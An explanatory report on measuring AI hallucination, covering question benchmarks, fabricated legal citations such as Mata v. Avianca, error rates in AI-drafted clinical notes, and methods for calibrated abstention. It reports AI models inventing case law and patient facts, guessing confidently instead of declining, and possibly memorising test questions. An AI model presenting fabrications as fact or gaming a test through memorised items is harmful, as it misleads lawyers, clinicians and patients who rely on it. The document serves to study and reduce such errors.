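SimpleQA Verified covers more general subjects, including politics, art, sport, geography and music. Google made it from SimpleQA, an OpenAI test with questions written by people, by removing questions that were too similar, balancing the topics and correcting the answer key. This left 1,000 questions. The original authors had selected questions that were difficult for GPT-4, and Google partly filtered them again using newer models. As with AA-Omniscience, this selection raises the error rates.

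A grading model marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. As Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* explains, Google then combines two figures: the share of all questions that the model got right and the share of its attempts that were right. The combination is their harmonic mean, which simplifies to

score = 2 × right answers ÷ (all questions + attempted questions)

Suppose model A attempts all 100 questions and gets 50 right, while model B attempts 60 and gets 45 right. Model A scores 100 ÷ 200, or 0.50, and model B scores 90 ÷ 160, or 0.56. The formula rewards declining to answer, but only slightly. An extra attempt with probability *p* of being right adds 1 to the denominator and an average of 2*p* to the numerator, so guessing raises the score whenever *p* is more than about half the current score. A model scoring 0.56 gains from any guess with more than a 28% chance of being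 right.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the test independently, reports only the share of questions answered correctly. Because models differed so much in their willingness to answer, in August 2026 it began adding an instruction that describes the exercise as "a guessing game, not a test" and asks for a best guess. Without the instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%, so differences in accuracy partly reflected how willing each model was to answer.

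With the new instruction, the models that Epoch re-tested declined to answer under 1% of questions on average, down from 15%. The change makes sense for comparing how much models know, but Epoch's current scores no longer measure hallucination. A model that never declines will give a wrong answer to nearly every question it misses, so its hallucination rate on this test will be close to 100%, however carefully it behaves elsewhere. The result also shows that a few words can make a model much less cautious. A company could do this by accident if it tells its chatbot to always give users an answer.

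Epoch suspects that the training data for one model, Qwen3-Max-Instruct, included the questions. This is a particular danger for recall tests, because they can't distinguish memorised answers from broader knowledge of the subject.

### Faithfulness to a supplied document

In much professional work, the user supplies the facts. A lawyer may attach contracts, or an insurer a claimant's medical records. A faithfulness test gives the model such documents and checks whether its answer agrees with them. The grader has to compare the answer with the documents, not with general knowledge.

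Harvey LAB-AA, a test that Artificial Analysis built with the legal software company Harvey, has 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. The model being tested works as an agent and produces the kind of documents a lawyer might deliver. Three language models grade the work against a list of requirements, and the task's score is the share of graders that pass it on every requirement. The current version also checks the work against the source documents and scores the task zero if it finds a material hallucination, even if the work meets every requirement. This is sensible for legal work because one invented clause can make a whole memo unsafe to use. However, a task can also score zero because the work is incomplete, so subtracting the final score from 100% does not give a hallucination rate.

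MLCR-AA, from the company Wisedocs, has 60 questions about long and fragmented medical records. An answer passes only if at least two of three judges find it complete and free of claims that contradict the record. A judge applying this rule literally could pass a summary that adds a symptom the notes do not mention, because the addition does not contradict them. A stricter rule would require the record to support every claim, but judges would then have to decide which inferences from the record are fair.

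Some tests that use documents are poor at detecting invented material. GDP.pdf, from the company Surge AI, has 100 tasks based on 4,592 pages of professional documents and grades answers against 1,275 criteria. In the version that Artificial Analysis runs, the grader receives the task, the answer and one criterion at a time, but not the document. It can catch a wrong figure if a criterion gives the right one, but it cannot check statements that the criteria don't cover.

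AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, has a similar limit. Its graders do not see the source files and are told to judge whether citations are "present, specific, and well-formed". An invented citation could be all three. This is not a serious fault in a test of general office skills, but a buyer should not treat a high score on either test as evidence that a model is faithful to its sources.

A language model used as a judge may favour work by models from its own family. To reduce this bias, Artificial Analysis uses judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for AA-Briefcase. Mixing judges does not help with mistakes that all of them tend to make, which only a comparison with human graders would reveal.

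### Long conversations

A test with single questions cannot measure how one error leads to another in a conversation. A model may give a wrong date in its second reply and then base a calculation on it in its sixth. The user may also state something false, and the model may accept it.

A model's hallucination rate depends on what researchers count. Suppose a model gives ten replies in a conversation, each containing five factual claims, and two of the claims are false and in different replies. The hallucination rate is 4% if researchers count claims, 20% if they count replies and 100% if they count conversations. All three rates are correct. A patient who acts on everything the model wrote is probably most interested in the rate per conversation, while a developer trying to improve the model may prefer the rate per claim because it is less sensitive to the length of the conversation.

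HealthBench, an OpenAI test, uses 5,000 conversations about health. The model being tested writes a reply to each, and a grading model checks the reply against criteria written by physicians. Artificial Analysis runs the test with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the grader and adjusts the scores for length, because a model could otherwise score higher by writing longer replies that cover more of the criteria. The score combines many aspects of a good reply, so it does not isolate false statements. GPT-4.1 is also much older than the models it now grades and may miss errors that a newer grader would catch.

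HealthBench also supplies the earlier turns of each conversation, so it does not show whether a model builds on its own earlier mistakes. To test this, researchers have to have the model take part from the first turn. Each run then goes differently, so nobody can write a complete answer key in advance, and the grader has to pick out the factual claims and look each one up. The grader may fail to find support for an obscure claim that is true, or may find a page that makes the same error as the model.

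### The trend since 2025

The original AA-Omniscience used the same 6,000 questions until October 2026, so its scores can be compared over almost a year. Jackson and colleagues reported the first results in November 2025, when only three models had a net score above zero and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Gemini 3 Pro soon scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, although its hallucination rate was 88%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 43 and Gemini 4 Argon 42, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

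| Model and date | Accuracy | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), November 2025 | 39% | 49 | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | 36% | 31 | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 53% | 41 | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, February 2026 | 55% | 22 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra (max), September 2026 | 63% | 19 | 51% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high), September 2026 | 50% | 8 | 15% |

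(The wrong answers per 100 and some of the rates are calculations from the published scores.)

Google's models improved mainly by guessing less. Accuracy rose by only about two points from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the hallucination rate fell by 38 points, which roughly halved the number of wrong answers. Argon was then five points less accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview but gave fewer than half as many wrong answers.

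At OpenAI, greater knowledge contributed more to the improvement than greater caution did. GPT-5 failed to answer 61 questions in 100 correctly, and GPT-6 Astra failed on 37. If Astra had guessed as readily as GPT-5, it would have given about 30 wrong answers per 100 instead of 19. By this estimate, greater knowledge accounts for about 19 points of the 30-point fall in wrong answers since GPT-5, and greater caution for the other 11.

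Progress was uneven. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had a net score of 20, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 33 and Claude Opus 4.7 at 26. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* notes that GPT-5.5 knew more than its rivals but gave wrong answers more often and was less likely to say when it didn't know.

The hallucination rates of Anthropic's models have changed little, though they are only roughly comparable because the test has changed. Claude 4.1 Opus had a rate of about 49% on the original version in 2025, while Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 have rates of 50% and about 57% on version 1.1. Fable 5.2 has far fewer gaps in its knowledge than Claude 4.1 Opus had, but when it doesn't know an answer, it is still about as likely as not to give a wrong one.

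## Fabricated citations in court and errors in clinical use

Many lawyers and doctors now use language models at work. Courts have issued more than 2,300 decisions about filings that contained AI-fabricated material, and researchers have found false statements in AI-written medical notes and summaries. Hallucinations clearly reach professional work, but it is much harder to tell how often they do so per use or how often they hurt anyone.

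### Court decisions about invented cases

Lawyers cite earlier decisions to support their arguments, and a language model can easily invent a citation that looks right, with plausible names, a volume and a page number. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin began collecting court decisions about invented citations in April 2025. His database had 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

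Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a case if a court or tribunal discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds, or implies, that someone relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, though Charlotin uses his own judgement to include some decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. About two thirds are from the United States (1,492 of 2,184 in October 2026, according to Vaquill), partly because US court records are easier to get. Lee (2026) reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that a British tracker reached 100 cases that month, but it includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

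*Mata v. Avianca* made the problem famous. Two New York lawyers used ChatGPT for research on a personal injury claim against an airline, and their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the two lawyers submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. According to Charlotin's summary, the judge punished the lawyers for failing to check the citations and for defending them, as well as for the original mistake.

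In August 2025, a federal judge in Arizona sanctioned a lawyer who had appealed the denial of a Social Security claim. Cronkite News (2025) reports that the judge found 12 of the 19 cases in the lawyer's brief to be "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported". Three of the invented cases carried the initials of real Arizona judges.

Some penalties are now much larger than the one in *Mata*. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a Florida case that ended with an award of more than $85,000 in legal fees and a referral for disciplinary action. American courts imposed at least $145,000 in sanctions for fabricated citations in the first quarter of 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave*.

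In every case in the database, somebody eventually caught the error. Opponents and court staff still lost time looking for decisions that did not exist, and some of the people who cited them were heavily penalized. A self-represented person in Maine cited two fabricated cases in 2023, and the court dismissed the complaint and ordered them to pay legal fees. An invented case that misled a judge undetected could do more damage, but it would not appear in the database, which covers only decisions that discuss the error.

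### Why the number of cases is not an error rate

We can't calculate an error rate from Charlotin's count because the number of AI-assisted filings is unknown. If courts issued 1,500 of these decisions in a year, they would have caught fabrications in 1% of 150,000 AI-assisted filings, or 0.01% of 15 million.

Surveys show that AI use is common but do not supply the missing number. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. But most of the cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves, whom a survey of law firms does not cover.

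Some people may not think of themselves as using AI. For example, a senior prosecutor in England cited a made-up case in the High Court. The Guardian reported the error in November 2026 and understood that the case came from an AI response generated during an internet search, according to a passage quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026).

The number of errors is uncertain too, because a fabricated citation enters the database only if someone checks it, a court writes about it and Charlotin finds the decision. If judges checked citations more carefully, the count would rise even without more mistakes by lawyers or models.

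These problems also affect the trend. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in almost eight weeks of the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes the cases as still growing, which is true of the running total, but that total rises with every new case even when the quarterly count falls.

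The recent figures are also incomplete. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and late November, but only 117 of its cases date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were older decisions. More late additions will probably follow. The fall this autumn looks too large for them to explain all of it, so Charlotin is probably right that the number of cases is dropping. He also thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. That may be true of the cases courts have caught, but the database cannot show how many they have missed.

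Scientific papers allow better measurement because researchers can check every reference, including those nobody complained about. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Non-existent references rose sharply after language models came into wide use, with a conservative estimate of 146,932 in 2025 alone. That is 0.13% of all the references audited, and the share for 2025 must be higher because the audit covered other years too. These figures count references in papers written without AI, so the rate among AI-assisted papers is presumably higher still.

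### Tests of legal AI tools

Researchers can avoid the problem of unknown filings by giving models legal work and checking all of it. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models that had each been the default for free users. They checked more than 8,000 citations against two legal databases. The early GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25% of their citations, while the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, hallucinated 1.23%. The rate rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025.

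If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would have a 22% chance of containing at least one fabrication at the lowest of these rates and a 74% chance at GPT-5.1's rate. Newer models also put more citations in each document and choose less famous cases, which take longer to check. But the tasks resembled filings that had already got people into trouble, so the rates may be higher than in typical legal work. GPT-5.1 is a year old, and later models may have improved.

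Liu and colleagues counted a citation as hallucinated only if the case did not exist or its name did not match the volume and page, so they did not count a real case cited for something the court never decided. That kind of error may now matter more. In *A Ceaseless Struggle*, Calvert (2026) quotes a federal appeals court as saying in February that the problem often takes the form of false quotes or statements of law. A lawyer can find out in seconds that a case does not exist, but has to read a real one to discover that it does not support the argument.

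Specialist legal tools try to reduce hallucination by searching a database of real law before answering. Some vendors advertised these tools as free of hallucinations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, 2025) reports that when Stanford researchers tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, each hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of questions. GPT-4, the general-purpose model in the comparison, hallucinated more often. The products have changed since, so the range is best read as a result for the versions tested. It is also a share of questions, not citations, so it does not show that these tools were worse than GPT-5.1.

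In a newer test, from July 2025, the AI evaluation company Vals AI gave 200 legal research questions to three legal AI tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT, and practising lawyers who did not use AI. Graders judged whether each answer was correct, supported by citations and easy to understand. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the four AI products scored within four points of one another and all beat the lawyers. The lawyers did better on questions that needed deeper nuance, according to Scott's *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (2025).

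This is a close comparison between people and AI, since both answered the same questions and were graded on the same criteria. But it measures the overall quality of answers, so it does not replace the Stanford hallucination rates. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters were absent, so the test cannot show whether their products have improved. At least one user has since relied too heavily on a Westlaw AI tool, a Thomson Reuters product. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from the tool without confirming them.

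There is no good figure for how often lawyers get citations wrong without AI. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, reports that their checking program found more than ten citation slips in appeal briefs that predate language models. One brief gave the volume number as 216 instead of 276. If a chatbot had made this slip, it could have been counted as a hallucination under the paper's definition, because the case name would not match the reference. The paper describes outright invention of citations as "exceedingly rare" before generative AI.

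### Summaries of hospital records

A 2026 preprint by Bodanki and colleagues evaluated a tool that summarises patient records inside software from Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems. The study covered 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters in a group of seven hospitals, according to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026).

The researchers built an automated detector that splits a summary into small factual claims and checks them for hallucinations. They used 30 summaries to develop the detector and five to compare it with doctors' judgements, then ran it on the other 671. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims, or about seven of the roughly 60 claims in an average summary.

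The detector agreed with doctors on 96.95% of the 295 claims in the five comparison summaries and disagreed on nine. A 3% disagreement is large next to a 12% hallucination rate. If the same pattern held throughout, the true rate would be about 9% if all the disagreements were false alarms, or about 15% if they were all missed hallucinations. Five summaries are also a small sample for judging the detector.

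Yesil Science describes the flagged claims as fabricated, but its account does not grade their severity, so a wrong appointment date and a wrong drug dose would count equally. Some flagged claims may even be reasonable medical inferences. In *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Chiranthan, 2026), the average hallucination rate for standard clinic notes was 35% when graders counted anything not explicitly stated in the conversation, but 9% when they allowed for synonyms and sound clinical inference.

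The tool also used an average of only 5.8% of the available patient notes. Hospital notes often repeat one another, so a summary could ignore most of them and still cover the important facts. But the missing notes might contain an allergy or a test result that changes the treatment, and the 12% figure does not include omissions. When the tool summarised the same material twice, only 37.9% of the 385 pairs of summaries had the same meaning, so two doctors could open the same record and read different accounts of the patient.

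### Notes from AI scribes

An AI scribe listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's note. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. The 31 doctors who volunteered used a scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of the drafts, usually on the day of the visit. They found hallucinations in 41 notes (11.5%) and omissions in 64 (18%). Another 33 notes (9.3%) wrongly included or misattributed something someone had actually said.

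The doctors also rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if uncorrected. Nineteen notes, or 5.3%, had an error rated 4 or 5, and nine of these notes had a hallucination that serious. Errors rated 4 included a false statement that a patient had diabetes and an instruction to start aspirin that was not part of the plan. The ratings depended on each doctor's judgement. Doctors can also more easily notice when a note invents part of a conversation they remember than when it has an error involving something they have forgotten.

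The hallucination rates in the Davis and Epic studies are nearly equal, but the first is a share of notes and the second a share of claims. Other studies use different units. Clinicians found hallucinations in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences in experiments reported in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Pimenta, 2025). Pimenta works at Tortus AI, a medical AI company. An older test, reported in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025), used GPT-4 to summarize 100 emergency visits. Hallucinations appeared in 42% of the summaries, but the errors had an average harm score of only 0.57 out of 7.

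| Study | Material | Hallucination rate | Potential harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodanki and colleagues | Hospital record summaries | 11.8% of claims | No grading reported |
| Taylor and colleagues | Draft clinic notes | 11.5% of notes | Serious hallucinations in 2.5% of notes |
| Pimenta | Experimental clinical notes | 1.5% of sentences | Not comparable with the other scales |
| Kornblith | Emergency visit summaries | 42% of summaries | Three errors scored 4 or more out of 7 |

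AI scribes can also transcribe words incorrectly. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a scribe that turned the drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care", which would mislead hardly anyone. The scribe also added "Advice: continue chemotherapy" to a cardiology note after a patient described their cancer treatment. That error is more dangerous because it looks like an ordinary instruction.

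*Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports that an AI scribe using video and audio got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong, or about 2%, in a test with simulated medication histories. In one error, it recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies. The researchers used a human scribe's record as the correct answer, so the test did not measure how often human scribes make errors.

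### How doctors' own notes compare

Doctors make mistakes in their notes too, so an AI error rate is hard to interpret without a human one. The best comparisons use the same patients or the same kind of document. At NYU Langone Health in New York, researchers used 100 general medicine admissions to test an AI tool that drafts accounts of a patient's hospital stay. Junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI drafts than of the doctors' drafts, but senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*.

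*AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that AI summaries drafted from hospital records reduced safety risks after patients went home, whereas rushed doctors often wrote incomplete ones.

These results may conflict less than they seem to, because one focuses on false statements and the other on missing information. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* found a similar split in a small study of 18 appointments, each with one note by a clinician and one by an AI scribe. The clinicians' notes scored slightly higher for accuracy (4.83 out of 5 against 4.67), while the AI notes scored higher for thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94). *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* reports that omissions are also common in existing intensive care records.

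So doctors may leave out more and AI may get more wrong, but the evidence for this is limited. Eighteen pairs of notes are too few to establish a 0.16-point difference in accuracy. Omissions were also the AI's most common error at Davis. That study did not grade notes that doctors had written alone, so it provides no human figure to compare directly with its 5.3%.

### The potential harm of medical advice

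A model that advises on treatment can do harm without stating anything false, for example by failing to mention an urgent test. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that covers both bad advice and missing advice. Its 100 cases are based on real questions that doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists, and it lists 4,249 actions that a doctor might consider. Three doctors rated each action from 1 to 9. Recommending an action rated 1 or failing to recommend one rated 9 counts as a severe error, but only if all three doctors agree.

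In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a dangerous reaction to an infusion of a cancer drug. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and involving her oncologist and an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and protective drugs. Gemini's answer is a serious error of judgement, though it does not necessarily contain a hallucination.

In the 2026 results, the systems tested made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Medical tools that search clinical sources before answering had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so a hospital that checked only for false statements would miss most of them. For comparison, doing nothing would have been a severe error in 37% of cases.

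The rates don't predict how many patients AI will injure, because they assume a doctor follows the advice as if it were complete, and because the automated grader often marked an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Wu and colleagues warn against reading the rates as real clinical event rates.

They also gave six cases each to 101 American doctors, who worked with and without AI. Doctors did better when they could use GPT-5.4, but still scored below leading models working alone, partly because they often left out good suggestions the AI had made. The comparison is fairly direct because the doctors faced the same cases and grading as the models, but it uses an overall score that combines correct, missing and harmful recommendations. It does not give the share of doctors' answers with a severe error, so we can't compare doctors with the range of 2.9% to 24.6%.

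### From errors to injuries

None of the medical figures above is a count of injured patients. A false statement in a draft note hurts someone only if the doctor misses it, someone acts on it and the action does damage. The number of injuries is therefore

serious errors in drafts × share missed × share of those that cause injury

At Davis, 5.3% of 7,545 notes would be about 400 notes with a potentially serious error. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose doctors missed one in ten of these errors and one in ten of the missed errors injured a patient. There would be about four injuries, or about 20 if doctors missed half the errors. The Davis study measured neither rate. Doctors left unchanged 14.9% of the notes for which the researchers had editing data, but many drafts had nothing wrong with them, so this does not show how many errors got through.

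*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports that doctors miss some errors. Hospitals could find out what happens after doctors miss an error by checking a sample of signed notes against recordings of the visits, then following the patients whose notes were wrong. A review described in *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors* (Yesil, 2026) found that health systems were measuring whether doctors liked their AI scribes while neglecting basic patient safety.

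## Getting a model to decline when it is unsure

A system built on a language model can make fewer errors by answering fewer questions. It estimates how likely each answer is to be right, gives the answer if the estimate is above a threshold, and otherwise passes the question to a person. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a classifier should refuse to classify, given how bad an error is compared with a refusal. The hard part for language models is estimating confidence well.

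### Coverage and the error rate

Two numbers describe how such a system performs:

coverage = questions answered ÷ all questions

error rate among answers = wrong answers ÷ questions answered

The share of questions a model answers and its accuracy on those answers can each mislead when reported alone. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The second might do just as well as the first if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about, even though the first looks far more careful.

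They also measured both numbers for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on trivia questions. For every 1,000 questions, their results work out as follows:

| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Error rate among answers | Passed to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 781 | 111 | 14.2% | 219 |
| Strict | 460 | 14 | 3.1% | 540 |

The strict threshold prevents 97 wrong answers but also withholds 224 right ones, so a person has to handle 321 more questions, or about 3.3 for each error avoided. A hospital would probably accept that trade-off. The penalty rule for wrong answers described earlier is one way to turn such a judgement into a threshold.

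As the threshold gets stricter, the model has to decline more questions to avoid each further error. At a threshold between the loose and strict ones, it answers 602 questions and gets 35 wrong. Moving from the loose threshold to this one means declining between two and three more questions per error avoided, while moving from this one to the strict threshold means declining about seven.

When a model declines to answer and passes the question to a person, it can also change how that person decides. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment in which clinicians treated simulated patients with acute respiratory failure. Withholding the AI's harmful predictions reduced the damage from clinicians following bad advice. But when clinicians learned that the AI had abstained, they more often failed to treat a condition the patient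 had.

### Calibration and discrimination

A threshold is useful only if right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. This property is called *discrimination*, and a model can be well calibrated without it.

Suppose two models each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. Model A reports 80% confidence every time, so it is perfectly calibrated. But a 75% confidence threshold for answering lets through all 200 errors, and an 85% threshold blocks every answer. Model B reports 95% confidence on 700 questions and gets 665 right. It reports 45% on the other 300 and gets 135 right. It is also perfectly calibrated, but a 90% threshold lets through 700 answers, of which only 35 (5%) are wrong.

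The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Model A scores 0.5 and Model B about 0.83. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports AUROC alongside calibration because a model like A would look perfect on calibration alone.

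Poor calibration is fairly easy to repair. If answers given at 90% confidence are right only 70% of the time, a developer can relabel 90% as 70%. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), this kind of adjustment cut the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy in four models from 16–27 percentage points to about 3 or less. But relabelling does not change how answers rank by confidence, so it could not improve the models' AUROC, which was only 0.53 to 0.60. A vendor's claim of good calibration is therefore very weak evidence that a confidence threshold will catch errors.

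### Asking the model

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate is to ask for one, which can be done with any chatbot. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked them how likely each answer was to be right. A quarter of the questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

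The Brier score is the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and someone who guesses at random among four options and always reports 25% confidence scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser.

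Even strong models differ in how well their stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six models on questions about financial documents. When the models had only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers, but only 83% were right. Withholding answers below 90% confidence would therefore have blocked nothing. Anthropic's Fable 5 got 13 of 123 answers wrong, and the same threshold would have blocked eight of those errors and 18 right answers, cutting the error rate from 10.6% to 5.2%. The true error rates are probably somewhat lower, because the grading program rejected some right answers over their format, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million".

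Another option is to ask the model to check the answer it just gave. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), this worked much better for one small model than using the average probability of the words in its answer. On school science questions, it raised the share the model could answer at a 10% error rate from 0.9% to 46.3%. The gain was much smaller on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where the error rate when answering 80% of questions fell only from 44.4% to 39.5%. A plausible reason is that a model that has learned a misconception may well judge an answer that repeats it correct.

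### Comparing repeated answers and reading internal activity

In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues published a method called *semantic entropy*, which asks the model the same question several times and measures how much the answers differ in meaning. As *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) explains, a second language model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If *p* is the share of answers in a group, the entropy in its simplest form is

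−Σ *p* ln *p*

added up over all the groups. Three wordings of one date form a single group and give an entropy of 0. The chatbot that gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai would score ln 3, or about 1.1, the highest possible for three answers. A system can decline whenever the entropy is too high.

Semantic entropy cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time, and it requires more compute than generating a single answer. It also works less well on long answers, which may contain dozens of facts. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports an AUROC of about 0.72 for semantic entropy on long answers, against more than 0.89 for the best *probes*.

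A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether an answer is right. Researchers train it on answers already marked right or wrong. Once trained, it takes little extra computation, but it needs the model's internal activity, which companies that sell access to their models usually do not share. Its performance varies between tests. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), probes scored at least 0.997 on one set of questions and 0.904 to 0.925 on TruthfulQA. A hospital would need to test a probe on its own questions before relying on it.

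### Conformal guarantees

Conformal methods choose a threshold that guarantees a success rate on average. One version splits each answer into claims, scores each by how well the evidence supports it, and deletes those that score below the threshold.

Suppose a developer wants 95% of answers to contain no false claims after this filtering, and has 99 past answers whose claims people have checked. For each answer, the developer finds the lowest threshold that would have deleted every false claim. The developer then sorts the 99 thresholds from lowest to highest and uses the 95th. If a new answer resembles the old ones, the threshold it needs is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The chosen threshold therefore has at least a 95% chance of being high enough to delete every false claim in the new answer.

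In general, with *n* checked answers and an allowed failure rate of α, the developer uses the threshold in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee is

probability that every remaining claim is true ≥ 1 − α

A 99.9% target needs at least 999 checked answers, because with fewer the formula selects a position past the end of the list. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) notes that in the standard form of the method, the success rate also exceeds the target by at most 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of checked answers. With 99 checked answers and a 95% target, the success rate would be between 95% and 96%.

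The guarantee assumes that past and future cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the odds. A system set up on adult patients' records therefore has no guarantee for children's records. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the guarantee did not hold when the questions changed or when distracting material was present. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average across all cases. If one question in six were difficult, a system could meet a 95% target by succeeding on 99% of routine questions and 75% of difficult ones.

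Filtering to a strict target also removes most of the content. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) tested the method on two small, older models that searched for documents before answering. With a 95% target, 95.8% to 97.2% of responses had no unsupported claims, compared with 55.6% to 76.0% without filtering. But only 9.7% to 51.4% of responses had any claims left, depending on the model and the questions. These results are a rough guide because the study used only 60 questions from each of three tests, and the model that wrote the answers also judged whether the claims were supported.

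An empty response counts as a success because it contains no false claims. Suppose a system with a 95% success target answers only 10 of 100 questions, and four of those answers contain a false claim. It meets the target with 96 successes, even though 40% of its answers are faulty. High-stakes users need a limit on the error rate among the answers given. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) offers such a limit. Its method estimates that error rate from checked cases, adds a margin for chance, and picks the loosest threshold for answering that still meets the target error rate.

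### Training models to express uncertainty

Developers can also train a model to report its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, rewarded a model with

result − (confidence − result)²

where the result is again 1 or 0. A right answer at 100% confidence earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1, while a wrong answer at 50% confidence earns only −0.25. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the model does best by reporting *p*, and its average reward is then *p*². It therefore has no reason to choose a worse answer just to be sure of its confidence.

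On questions that require combining several passages, this reward cut the calibration error from 0.37 with ordinary training to 0.03, while accuracy barely changed (63.0% against 62.1%). AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69, but many wrong answers would still have higher confidence than right ones.

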